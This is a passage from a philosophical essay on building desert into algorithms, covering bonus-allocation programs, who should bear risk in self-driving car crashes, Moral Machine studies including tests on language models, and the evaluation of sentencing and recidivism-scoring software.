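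The fourth candidate forbids making anyone worse off relative to others, given what each deserves. Together, the two prohibitions can rule out every action. Suppose Ari has 80 units, Becca has 90, and both deserve 100. Nobody can change Ari's level, but someone can raise or lower Becca's by 10. Raising it puts Ari further behind, and lowering it moves Becca further from what she deserves. If prohibitions always take priority, the only permissible choice is to do nothing. Kagan worries that this could happen almost all the time in the real world, where people fall short of what they deserve by very different amounts.

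A benefits program that handled claims one at a time would often be stuck in this way, because helping anyone except the person furthest behind would put someone else further behind by comparison. The designer could drop the comparative prohibition or let a large enough benefit override it. The second option requires a rule for weighing benefits against desert, which strict prohibitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

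What Greta and Kofi should receive depends on which duty the firm accepts. If it measures distance from desert in dollars, both positive duties favour paying Greta $6,000 and Kofi $4,000. The non-comparative prohibition allows up to $8,000 for Kofi, because having $4,000 too much leaves him no further from what he deserves than having $4,000 too little, and the remaining $2,000 still brings Greta closer to what she deserves. The comparative prohibition limits Kofi to $5,000, because Greta starts $2,000 further below what she deserves than he does, and paying him more than her would widen that gap.

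The prohibitions also depend on a starting point. If the firm normally pays each worker $5,000 and the program measures changes from there, even the non-comparative prohibition limits Kofi to $5,000. How hard either of them worked doesn't determine which starting point is right.

### Just rules and entitlements

John Rawls denied that justice is centrally about giving people what they morally deserve, at least where we could identify what they deserve before setting standards of justice. *Legitimate expectations* (2015), an encyclopedia entry on his work, describes this as one of the most radical features of his theory. Rawls thought just institutions should instead honour legitimate expectations, so if fair rules promise a reward for doing something, people who do it are entitled to the reward.

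Rawls took his opponents to believe that justice is happiness in proportion to virtue. Some of his objections are about how hard it would be for a government to match the two. These objections are weaker against a theory about wages or tax refunds, because a government or firm can at least count those. His argument from the unfairness of natural talents is broader and belongs with the objections about luck.

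The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Samuel Scheffler's interpretation of Rawls, on which people deserve what justice requires rather than whatever existing institutions give them. Someone living under an unjust regime can therefore deserve more than its laws allow. Critics reply that we need to know what people deserve before we can say what is just.

Scheffler also defends Rawls, and Hurka's *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic* responds to that defence. Scheffler argues that desert depends only on facts about the individual, which suits punishment, whereas a just share of resources depends on facts about other people too. Comparative desert weakens this contrast. If Adam can complain about Eve's lighter punishment, then desert can depend on other people even in criminal justice.

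Rawls's approach is most convincing once people have acted on a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a skater, Nancy, who wins a competition under reasonable rules, although the best possible rules would have demanded a different programme. She still has a good claim to the medal. Similarly, if the printing firm announced last January that bonuses would be based on each worker's share of the work, Greta can legitimately expect $6,000. The firm can't give the money to Kofi just because a forecast now favours him. If it had promised equal bonuses, and that rule was fair, each worker could expect $5,000.

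Rawls's test of fairness applies to a society's main institutions, not to individual bonus schemes. Under his difference principle, as Kuppler and colleagues summarise it, productive people may receive more only to the extent that this does the most for the worst off. Higher pay is therefore an incentive, as in utilitarianism, but its goal is to benefit the worst off.

Robert Nozick disagreed with Rawls about much of this, and *Feinberg and the Libertarians on Desert* calls the distinction between entitlement and desert pivotal to their debate. Nozick's theory entitles people to what they acquired justly, received through a just transfer, or obtained as redress for a past injustice. The theory is "historical" because only how people came to own things matters. It is also "unpatterned" because shares do not have to match anyone's merit, need or effort.

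Nozick would therefore reject a meritocratic rule for society as a whole. He would also reject Leben's "libertarian" formula, because dividing goods in proportion to contribution imposes a pattern. A program based on Nozick's theory would need contracts and ownership records but no data on how hard anyone worked. The owner of the printing firm could still choose to reward Greta because she deserves it, as long as the payments respected both workers' contracts. Desert would be one of the owner's private reasons, but it would not govern how the state divides resources.

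### Desert as the core of justice

Wu observes in a thesis on the subject that most philosophers writing on justice since the mid-twentieth century have denied its link with desert. Aristotle gave the link a mathematical form, holding that shares should be proportional to the relevant standard, which gives Greta $6,000 and Kofi $4,000. But his word for the standard, *axia*, can mean either desert or merit, and the proportion works equally well with effort, skill or noble birth.

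A theory that equates justice with people getting what they deserve has to say which deserved things count. If everything counted, a perfectly just society would have to ensure that people received every apology and thank-you note they deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a narrower version, limited to goods that governments provide and desert bases that are a proper concern of government. This version is still open to the worry, mentioned by Kuppler and colleagues, that a state may be paternalistic if it enforces one view of desert on citizens who disagree. The worry is less serious for a firm whose workers accept that a bonus should reflect their work.

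The political philosopher David Miller gives desert an important role in justice, but he also includes need and equality, and he thinks which principle applies depends on the context. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan gives desert a larger role. He defends meritocracy and thinks jobs and income should follow merit once people have had equal opportunities.

### Whether priority for the worse off is a form of desert

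Rendall (2013) argues in *Priority and Desert* that the priority view, which Parfit made famous, is desert-adjusted utilitarianism for cases with no other claims.

He starts from an objection by Michael Otsuka, Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey. In his version, two boys, Ernie and Bert, are losing their sight. A standard operation would leave both with a welfare of 0.8. A new operation has an equal chance of raising both to 1 or leaving both blind, with a welfare of 0.65. Its average result is 0.825, so many people would take the risk. In a second case, the new operation is certain to work, but only Ernie can have it, and it uses up the money for Bert's treatment. Ernie would reach 1 and Bert would fall to 0.65. Most people would be more inclined to choose the standard operation here.

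The priority view can't easily explain the change. Let f(w) be the value of a life with welfare w, where f rises more slowly as people become better off. In both cases, the expected value of the new operation is f(1) + f(0.65) and the value of the standard one is 2f(0.8), so the ranking of the operations must be the same in both, whatever the shape of f.

Rendall's solution is to make priority depend on competing claims. His argument has four main premises:

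1. To deserve something is to have a claim to it, whether or not one has earned it.
2. When people divide a good, all claims to it are comparative.
3. A unit of welfare has more value for the world when it goes to someone with a stronger claim.
4. Other things being equal, people who are worse off have stronger claims.

It follows that benefits to the worse off matter more. In the first case there is nothing to divide between the boys, so their welfare counts without adjustment and the gamble is worth taking. In the second case they have equal claims, so the part of Ernie's welfare above his fair share counts for less, and Bert loses welfare that would have counted for more.

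The argument depends mainly on its first premise. Rendall says that Bert may deserve a tricycle simply because Ernie already has one. If being worse off is enough to make someone deserving, it's unsurprising that priority for the worse off is a kind of desert. Someone who distinguishes Tomas's need from Ruth's desert can accept that both affect the value of a payment without treating them as the same thing.

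Rendall supports the second premise by asking whether people deserve as much during a famine as in normal times. But a shortage may only prevent people from getting what they deserve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the last person on Earth could deserve the crops she worked hard to grow, even though there is nobody to compare her with. Rendall could answer that nobody is distributing those crops. His fallback is that comparative claims would override any absolute ones when people have to divide something scarce. This weaker claim is more plausible and is enough for most of his argument.

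Together, the second and third premises have an odd consequence. Parfit imagines that Ernie and Bert draw lots for the new operation. Each then has an equal chance of 1 or 0.65, as in the first gamble, and does better on average than with the standard operation. Rendall thinks the standard operation may still be better, because the winner would get more than his share even though the loser had an equal claim. A hospital program that followed Rendall could therefore refuse a gamble that was in both boys' interests beforehand.

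He accepts that restoring Ernie's sight can have a different value when it happens at Bert's expense. This is consistent, but it makes a program harder to design. To score an outcome, the designer must record who else could have received the benefit as well as people's final welfare.

The fourth premise holds only if other things are equal. If recklessness weakens people's claims, Idris's lapsed insurance reduces the value of helping him. Rendall adds that if nobody is responsible for their character or effort, differences in welfare may be the only source of competing claims. His theory would then give priority to the worse off in every case. It would still differ from Parfit's, which depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, not relative to others.

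Rendall also warns that a ranking of outcomes may not be a direct guide to action, since people may achieve more by following a simpler rule. A designer could likewise use desert to judge a program's results without having the program calculate it in each case.

### Four ways to build desert into a program

The printing firm can use desert as a term in the objective, a hard constraint, a tie-breaker or a rule that it publishes in advance.

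As a term in the objective, desert competes with output. Let g and k be Greta's and Kofi's bonuses in thousands of dollars. The program could maximise:

V = 0.8k − λ × [(g − 6)² + (k − 4)²]

The first part is the extra output, and the second is the squared penalty for mismatch, again weighted by λ. When the program pays out the whole pool, the best bonus for Kofi is 4 + 0.2/λ, up to a maximum of 10. Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 moves $1,000 from Greta to Kofi.

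| Role of desert | Greta | Kofi |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 |
| Tie-breaker, exact ties only | $0 | $10,000 |
| Tie-breaker, ignoring output differences up to $1,600 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Objective, λ = 0.1 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Objective, λ = 0.2 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Constraint: move nobody further from what they deserve | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Constraint: put nobody further behind the other | $5,000 | $5,000 |
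| Constraint: pay exactly what each deserves | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Published rule: pay by share of work | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The rows for constraints assume that the program starts from zero and maximises output within the limit.

The weakest option is to use desert as a tie-breaker, which suits someone who thinks it should count only when nothing else separates the choices. Forecasts to the nearest cent almost never tie, so the rule almost never applies unless the designer sets a margin within which forecasts count as tied. A fairly wide margin is reasonable when the forecasts are unreliable, and it gives Greta some protection.

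Treating desert as an objective suits people who think that enough extra welfare can justify an undeserved payment. Greta's bonus then depends partly on predictions about Kofi, who can get more money by learning to seem harder to motivate. Treating desert as a constraint protects her from this, but the constraint can be impossible to satisfy. With only $9,000 in the pool, the program can't pay both workers exactly what they deserve, so the designer has to decide in advance what it should do when there isn't enough money.

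A published pay rule fits Rawls's approach, and it fits Nozick's if the rule is part of the workers' contracts. A utilitarian might choose the same rule because people work harder when they trust the firm to keep its promises. When new information arrives after the work is done, a utilitarian program has some reason to reconsider the payment if breaking the promise would do enough good, while a Rawlsian program pays what the firm announced.

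### Combining desert with need and equality

A pluralist doesn't have to choose a single principle. Suppose Kofi supports two children, and that dividing the pool by need alone would give Greta $2,000 and Kofi $8,000. The program could average the three divisions:

bonus = a × (share by desert) + b × (share by need) + c × (equal share), where a + b + c = 1

If desert has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each, Greta gets $4,750 and Kofi gets $5,250. If desert has a weight of 0.7 and the other two have 0.15 each, Greta gets $5,250 and Kofi gets $4,750. Greta and Kofi could agree about who worked harder, who needs more and what each deserves, and still disagree about the weights.

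Facts about desert can't settle that disagreement. They determine the $6,000 and $4,000 in the first term, but not the weight a, which sets how much that term matters compared with the other two. Kagan's account of value has the same limit. It covers value only from the standpoint of desert, so a complete theory would have to combine it with other values.

People can deserve a thing very strongly or only slightly, and a slight desert is easy to override. But these differences in strength mainly help us compare one desert claim with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any numbers we attach to them are partly arbitrary, so we cannot use them to convert Greta's year of work into an amount of Kofi's need.

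Another idea, associated with the philosophers George Sher and Julian Lamont, is that different desert claims rest on different values outside desert itself. A rescuer deserves a reward because courage and human life are valuable, and a good student deserves a high grade because academic achievement is valuable. On this view, the importance of those values could help determine how much weight each claim gets, but someone would still have to compare them with need.

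More data wouldn't help either. Kuppler and colleagues separate predicting outcomes, such as how Kofi will respond to a bonus, from deciding who gets what. Better records can improve the $800 forecast, but they can't show how much extra output would justify underpaying Greta. A program could estimate weights from managers' past decisions, but it would only reproduce the managers' priorities.

The firm could avoid a weighted average by putting the principles in order, for example by meeting urgent needs first and dividing the rest by desert. It would then have to decide which needs are urgent. Miller instead chooses the principle according to the context. A bonus rewards work, so the firm could pay it by desert and leave support for Kofi's children to a public benefit based on need. This approach works less well for the flood fund, because the town wants to help people in need and also feels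 that it owes something to Ruth. The council would have to choose an order or a set of weights, and it should publish its choice before anyone applies.

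## Assigning harm, risk and punishment by desert

Greta and Kofi both stand to gain from the bonus pool, but other programs help decide who gets hurt. A self-driving vehicle that cannot stop in time may have to steer towards one person or another, and some judges consult software before they send someone to prison. People's past conduct seems relevant to both decisions, but in different ways. Many people think a prison sentence should be what the offender deserves, while hardly anyone thinks a vehicle should hit someone because they deserve it.

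### Who should bear the risk of a crash

The simplest rule for a vehicle is to minimise expected harm. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, accepts a version of this rule for crashes where everyone has an equal right not to be hurt. His version ignores harms too small to weigh against the most serious one. Under it, for example, a driver should set off a rockslide that destroys a thousand people's parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm.

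Kauppinen thinks the rule goes wrong when some of the people at risk created the danger. In his main example, three students, Tom, Dick and Harry, are racing each other home from a party. They jump over a wall without looking and land in front of Ricky's truck. She has no time to brake and can only miss them by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Steering towards Sven would put one life at risk instead of three, but Kauppinen argues that it would be wrong.

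His argument starts from the assumption that people have rights that others may not violate just to reduce the total harm. Someone can lose the right not to be harmed in a particular way, and is then liable to that harm. In an accident, he argues, people become liable by being responsible for a situation in which somebody has to bear a risk. That requires three things:

- They were in a position to know that their action might well create such a situation.
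- They could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
- They acted voluntarily.

The students meet all three conditions. Kauppinen supports the link between responsibility and liability with luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck rather than from responsible choice. The students chose to take a risk that turned out badly, but Sven would be hurt through luck alone, and it is unfair to make him bear the consequences of their fun. The final premise is that anyone who can direct a risk towards either a liable person or someone who is not liable should normally direct it towards the liable person. Kauppinen concludes that Ricky should not swerve.

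A similar case shows why the conditions matter. Three marathon runners take a wrong turn because of misleading signs and jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car, with good reason to believe the road is closed to traffic. They move just as the students did, but they keep their rights because they could not have known about the danger. Billy should therefore steer towards the one pedestrian on the pavement rather than the three runners.

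The word "normally" in the last premise allows exceptions that programmers would have to define. Kauppinen accepts that preventing a catastrophe could justify harming someone who is not liable, and that a driver may not have to steer towards her own child. He doesn't say how many reckless students it would take to justify hitting Sven.

### Why liability works better than desert in a crash

Suppose a woman crosses against a red light to catch her bus. She may deserve a small fine, but death would be far out of proportion to what she did. A vehicle that tried to give people what they deserve would therefore have no reason to hit her, but it would have some reason to make her suffer a little, even if the road were otherwise empty.

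Liability avoids both results. It matters only when someone has to bear a risk, and it is then a reason for the liable person to bear it rather than a man on the pavement. Kauppinen likewise says that the students do not deserve to be put in danger, although endangering them would not wrong them.

Judging liability also requires less information about people's lives than judging desert, because liability depends only on how the particular danger arose. Overall desert could depend on everything a person has ever done, so a vehicle that assigned harm by desert would need information about, for example, whether the man on the pavement was cruel to his children.

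Liability comes in degrees, and someone who is only slightly liable should not have to bear all the harm. Kauppinen returns to McMahan's example of a careful driver whose car is heading for a pedestrian. If the pedestrian could save herself by sending the car into a tree, so that the driver lost a leg and she lost a finger, she should do that instead of killing him.

### Whether the passenger should bear the risk

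Kauppinen draws a more controversial conclusion about people who use self-driving cars. Jerry looks after his car well, and it has never hurt anyone. One day a freak fault sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside, and both options carry a high risk of death. The argument that it should choose the ravine has seven steps:

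1. Jerry knew, or should have known, that using the car might one day put an innocent person in serious danger, and he had reasonable alternatives. He is therefore at least slightly responsible.
2. Anyone who is even slightly responsible for such a danger is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So Jerry is liable, but only to a low degree.
4. Janey is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. If a third party can direct a risk towards a liable person or someone who is not liable, and no other moral consideration applies, they must direct it towards the liable person.
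6. The car's programmer is a third party.
7. So the programmer must make the car direct the risk, or most of it, towards Jerry by default.

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin reject the first step. They argue that someone whose self-driving car crashes has acted no differently from other users and is simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free Jerry from blame, but that liability does not require blame.

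That is a good reply, but the first step has another weakness. People are responsible only for risks that are more than negligible, which is why Janey isn't responsible for lying near a road. The safer self-driving cars become, the harder it is to say that Jerry took more than a negligible risk and Janey did not. The step also fails for a blind man who has no other way to get to work, because giving up the car would be too great a sacrifice.

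The sixth step matters because drivers may have some freedom to put their own lives first (Kauppinen leaves this open), but a programmer with no special duty to Jerry has no such freedom. Selling someone a car hardly seems enough to justify killing a stranger to save him, even if the carmaker claims to owe its customers special protection. Kauppinen would let owners choose settings that sacrifice themselves for others, but not settings that guarantee their own survival.

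Putting the whole risk on Jerry may still seem harsh when he is only slightly liable. Kauppinen suggests that the car could divide the risk by choosing at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of risking Jerry's life and a one in five chance of risking Janey's. Human drivers could not do this. Janey could fairly object to bearing even a fifth of a risk that she did nothing to create.

A car can protect Janey without judging anyone's state of mind. Distinguishing the reckless students from the lost runners is much harder. Kauppinen thought the self-driving cars of his time, which still sometimes misread traffic lights, could not make such judgements. Better cameras would solve only part of the problem, because what excuses the runners is a misleading sign earlier on their route.

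He suggests that people might have to take over driving where collisions with pedestrians are likely. This would probably cause more accidents overall, but human judgement would save some innocent people. The net benefit is doubtful, since many victims of the additional accidents would also be innocent.

### Fairness between rich and poor road users

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey focuses more on how risk is distributed across many crashes than on who caused each one. He considers the period when self-driving cars will share the road with human-driven cars. Self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first, so if they always protect their own occupants, wealthier people will become safer by shifting risk onto poorer people.

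In one of his cases, a self-driving car rounds a bend on a narrow cliff road and meets a bus that has swerved into its lane to avoid an animal. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be safe. A car that put its occupant first could stay in its lane.

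Berkey argues that fairness forbids programming cars to systematically favor their occupants over people in other vehicles. He cites a survey in which most American consumers said they would rather buy such a car. In his view, no firm may be the first to sell these cars, but once one has, its competitors are probably allowed to follow.

Kauppinen and Berkey both oppose cars that always protect their occupants, but their reasons can conflict. Suppose a cleaner driving an old car home from a night shift drifts across the line into the path of a self-driving car carrying a banker. If the cleaner could reasonably have avoided driving while tired, Kauppinen's principle directs the risk towards her. Passengers in self-driving cars don't make mistakes of this kind, so over thousands of crashes the principle could concentrate risk on people who cannot afford such cars, which is the pattern Berkey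 wants to avoid.

Kauppinen can reply that the cleaner is not responsible if she had no reasonable way to get home. But the banker's car cannot determine that in half a second. The safer policy is to use responsibility mainly to protect people like Janey and to give occupants of different vehicles equal weight. This fits Berkey's remark that fair shares of risk probably differ when pedestrians or cyclists are involved.

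### Helmets and personal features

The philosopher Patrick Lin describes a well-known problem for cars that minimise harm. A car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the crash would have a 20 per cent chance of killing the rider with the helmet and a 60 per cent chance of killing the other. The car aims for the rider with the helmet, who is in more danger because she was careful. If motorcyclists knew this, some might stop wearing helmets.

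Kauppinen's principle does not solve the problem. Riding without a helmet makes an injury worse, but it doesn't create the situation in which the car has to hit someone. Neither rider is more liable than the other, so the car must still minimise harm, which again means hitting the rider who wears a helmet.

A car that aimed for the rider without a helmet would in effect punish him for not wearing one with a 60 per cent chance of death. A better option is to ignore the helmet and choose at random, as if both riders had the same chance of survival. The average chance of a death would then be 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the car always aimed for the helmeted rider. That is a large added risk for the sake of fairness in a single crash, but it could be justified if aiming for helmeted riders led many of them to give up their helmets.

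The 2017 guidelines from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibit any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, in an unavoidable crash. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. They also forbid those who help create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. This last rule fits Kauppinen's conclusion about Jerry and Janey.

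The ban on personal features rules out sparing a young athlete over a frail pensioner because of age or fitness. It does not clearly apply to wearing a helmet or jumping over a wall, since these are things people do. A carmaker following the guidelines would still have to decide whether conduct counts.

### What the public prefers

The Moral Machine is an online survey that asked people who should die when a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. More than 4 million users made 40 million decisions (Knight Science Journalism, 2018). *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) found that people generally preferred to spare those crossing the road legally over those crossing illegally. They also preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The strength of each preference is the difference between the two characters' chances of being spared (*Exploring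 Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2025).

The preference for lawful pedestrians varied between countries. Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) quotes a passage reporting that people from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing. The researchers suggest that this is because these people are used to seeing others break rules and go unpunished.

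Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put the same dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' choices broadly matched the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to follow them with fewer exceptions. A mild majority preference among people could therefore become a nearly fixed rule in every car that used the same model.

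bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. Proprietary models, and open-source models with more than 10 billion parameters, came relatively close to human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with people improves with model size in a regular pattern called a power law. These are results about overall agreement, so a model could match people well on average and still treat jaywalkers quite differently. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also describes such models as brittle and inconsistent when moral values conflict.

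Even perfect agreement with the public would not show that a car should spare people who obey the law. The way the survey asked its questions may have shaped the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people seemed to favour unequal treatment because the survey made them choose between two victims. When people could choose to treat lives equally, most did. Their main examples are sex, age and wealth, so the result is less telling about jaywalkers, who would be treated differently because of something they did.

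The survey also removed most of the uncertainty of a real crash. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* points out that respondents knew the characters' physical condition for certain.

Breaking the law is also a poor proxy for responsibility. The lost marathon runners may be crossing illegally, but they are not to blame and Kauppinen would not hold them liable. A driver can keep to the speed limit and still be reckless in fog. If popularity were enough to justify a rule, it would also justify sparing women over men, which the survey's respondents preferred in nearly all countries but the German guidelines prohibit. Sparing people because they obey the law needs a reason such as Kauppinen's, whose strength does not depend on how many people agree with it.

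### Ranking crimes and fixing amounts

A court sentences an offender after the harm has happened, so it can't justify the penalty by the need to choose who will bear an unavoidable risk. Retributivism is the view that punishment is justified because the offender deserves it, and that it should be proportionate to what they deserve. For retributivists, the desert base is the seriousness of the crime, which depends on how much harm it did and how culpable the offender was.

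Proportionality requires more serious crimes to be punished more severely, and equally serious crimes equally severely. But Ryberg (2023) points out in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that ranking punishments this way does not determine how severe each one should be. A country could meet both requirements and still imprison people for 25 years for minor theft, as long as worse crimes led to longer sentences. It could also punish murder with a $100 fine, as long as less serious crimes led to smaller fines.

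Some retributivists try to set the amount of punishment by first choosing the harshest and mildest penalties and assigning them to the worst and most trivial crimes. The penalties for all other crimes then depend on those two. If the maximum is 40 years in prison, a crime halfway up the scale might lead to 20 years, but if the maximum is 10, the same crime would lead to five.

The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch thinks that even the most serious crimes should seldom lead to more than five years in prison, far less than Western countries now impose. His theory justifies punishment partly as a way of expressing blame. Whether a machine can blame anyone is a separate question. Brooks (*A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, 2025) finds three problems with how the theory justifies and distributes punishment, and thinks not all of them can be solved.

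### Whether equal sentences are fairer

Judges often give different sentences for similar crimes. A four-year study in Nebraska found that one judge gave drug offenders prison sentences twice as long as a colleague did in similar cases. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao proposes to reduce such differences with an algorithm trained on past sentences. A judge would enter the facts of a case and see the typical sentence for similar cases. The judge could depart from it but would have to give reasons, and the new sentence would be added to the data.

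Ryberg assumes that this would work and that sentences would cluster more closely around the average, but he doubts that they would be more just. Retributivists generally think that many current sentences are too harsh, so the average is the wrong sentence to cluster around.

Suppose two burglars each deserve four years in prison, but one judge gives four years and another gives six. If an algorithm moves both sentences to the average, each burglar gets five years. If the algorithm instead follows most judges elsewhere, who give six years for similar burglaries, it recommends six for both.

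| Sentences | Difference between burglars | Total undeserved years | Sum of squared excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 years | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 years | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 6 years | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Ryberg's argument concerns changes like the one from the first row to the second, where the average stays the same. The disparity disappears, but the burglars together still serve two undeserved years, and neither gets the right sentence. The last row also has no disparity, but it is worse because the total excess doubles.

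The squared column matters because an extra year might be worse for someone who has already been punished too much, a possibility that Ryberg mentions only in a footnote. In that case, five and five would be better than four and six. Ryberg says he knows of nobody who has defended this view of punishment, but it closely resembles Kagan's view that a unit of welfare matters more the further someone is from what they deserve. The case for Chiao's algorithm is therefore stronger than Ryberg allows, provided that the algorithm does not raise the average.

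Someone could also say that equal treatment is valuable in itself, which is the idea of comparative desert behind Adam's complaint about Eve. Ryberg considers three ways to combine this with giving offenders the right amount:

- If equality always comes first, a court that has given one petty thief 20 years must give the next one 20 years as well.
- If the right amount always comes first, a tiny improvement in the average sentence would justify enormous differences between offenders.
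- If both matter and neither always wins, someone has to say how much each one counts. Ryberg finds this the most appealing option, but says that nobody has worked out the weights.

Sometimes the exact weights make no difference. Five and five has the same total excess as four and six, so any weight on equality favours five and five. The weights matter when an algorithm changes the average as well as the spread, as real systems may do.

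Equal sentences could also have practical benefits, such as greater trust in the courts. But Ryberg notes that a disparity can damage people's trust only if they notice it. They are likely to notice if judges treat a minority more harshly, and less likely to notice differences that follow no simple pattern.

These problems lead to what he calls the dilemma of AI-based sentencing. An algorithm trained on actual sentences will reproduce their harshness. Training one on ideal sentences would require judges to work out the right punishment in a very large number of past cases, and the results could be so far from current law that no government would accept them. As a middle course, a court could cut the typical sentence by a fixed share. With a quarter off, the burglars would each get four and a half years instead of six. That would still need political support, but much less than five-year sentences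 for murder would.

Chiao thinks we should compare algorithms with current practice, not with an ideal that no court achieves. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what the ideal is. This is partly right. Someone who knows only that sentences are too long can tell that giving two offenders six years each is worse than giving one four years and the other six, but not whether giving them five years each would be better than four and six.

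### How to score a sentencing algorithm

Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the problem to every algorithm that recommends sentences, whatever its design. Malaysia already uses such systems in some criminal cases. Ryberg supposes that engineers have solved the usual problems of bias, secrecy and cost, and considers three criteria a court could use to tell which of two algorithms is better.

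A court that chooses the algorithm whose sentences are closest to those of human judges may choose one that repeats the judges' mistakes. If a biased judge would give someone eight months in prison and an unbiased one would give six, the algorithm should recommend six.

It could instead choose the algorithm that comes closest to the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is right in principle but of little use in practice. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and none of the theories is precise enough. Retributivists have said little about exact amounts, and utilitarians often lack the evidence to choose between, say, six months and seven.

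Finally, the court could choose the more lenient algorithm, because many theorists of different kinds agree that current sentences are too harsh. Taken literally, this criterion would favour an algorithm that let every murderer go free. It also does not settle the choice when each algorithm is more lenient in some cases. In Ryberg's example, one algorithm gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, and the other gives them 4, 3 and 9 months.

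If each person deserves two months, the first algorithm gives 11 undeserved months in total and the second gives 10, so the second looks better. But if we square each person's excess before adding, the first scores 53 and the second 54, so the first looks better. To choose between them, a court would have to decide how quickly the wrong of excessive punishment grows with the size of the excess.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas replied with a criterion based on expert agreement. Experts with different views about punishment would each choose the best sentence for a range of cases. The mean or median of their answers for each case would be the target, and the better algorithm would be the one whose sentences were closer to the targets overall. Douglas presents this as a rule of thumb that is very likely to identify the better algorithm, not as a definition of a just sentence.

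Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, likes the idea but raises three objections. Experts disagree about the type of punishment as well as its length, and a prison term cannot be averaged with community service. An average can also be a sentence that no expert thinks is right, such as two years when a utilitarian recommends one and a retributivist recommends three. Finally, if theories of punishment do not yield exact sentences, experts who rely on them may have no numbers to average.

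The second objection is the weakest. If a court thinks one year and three years are equally likely to be right, choosing two guarantees an error of one year but avoids any risk of an error of two. That is sensible if an error of two years is more than twice as bad as an error of one. The University of Aberdeen's *The Convergence Requirement Summary* instead recommends the most lenient sentence that any reasonable theory supports, in this case one year, because nobody can be confident which theory is correct.

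The third objection is more serious, but it doesn't make expert opinion useless. Experts who cannot choose between three years and four may still agree that ten is too many. They could therefore rule out a bad algorithm, even if they could not choose between two similar ones. Ryberg is mainly concerned with similar algorithms, because he thinks governments will mostly consider systems that stay close to current sentences.

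### Longer sentences for predicted crimes

Many courts use software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The software does not recommend a sentence, but judges can use its prediction to set one. In 2013, Paul Zilly was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's high risk score from COMPAS, one such program, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

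For a retributivist, the extra year is hard to justify. How serious the theft was depends on the harm it did and on how culpable Zilly was when he did it, and the chance that he will steal again changes neither. If he deserved one year for the theft, the second year is punishment for something he has not done.

A high score does not show why a person is likely to reoffend, so it is not enough to show that the person has a bad character and is therefore more culpable. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about whether the offender's parents separated and whether family members have been to jail. If a difficult childhood affects what an offender deserves, it more plausibly reduces the punishment, so a judge who adds time for a high score may be moving the sentence further from what the offender deserves.

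Utilitarians can defend predictive sentencing more easily than desert theorists can, because they justify punishment by its effects. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) argues that Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics can justify courts' use of risk predictions. Potential victims have interests too, and an offender cannot burgle houses while he is in prison.

Whether a longer sentence does more good than harm is an empirical question. Ryberg quotes a review by the criminologist Michael Tonry, who found little or no reason to believe that harsher punishments deter more crime than milder ones, and concluded that prison makes many offenders more likely to commit crimes later. Any crimes Zilly would have committed during his extra year in prison therefore have to be weighed against any he commits later because of that year.

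The score may also depend on who or what produces it. In a pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, 47 per cent of AI models' assessments were in the "Medium-High" to "High" range, compared with 30 per cent of human professionals' assessments. If judges added time for high scores, replacing the professionals with these models could lengthen sentences even if the offenders were the same.

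*'Hard AI Crime'* describes a compromise called limiting retributivism, which allows punishment to serve aims such as prevention but never to exceed what the offender's guilt warrants. Suppose two thieves each deserve at most two years. A judge could give one year to the thief with a low risk score and two years to the thief with a high score. Neither gets more than he deserves, although the thief given two years could complain, as Adam did, that someone equally guilty was treated better.

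Under this rule, a risk score can be a reason to shorten a sentence but never to exceed the deserved maximum. The judge still has to know what that maximum is. The rule allows Zilly's two-year sentence for stealing the lawnmower and tools if he deserved two years, but not if he deserved only one. The judge cannot determine which he deserved just by ranking his theft against other crimes.

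## Learning judgements of desert from people

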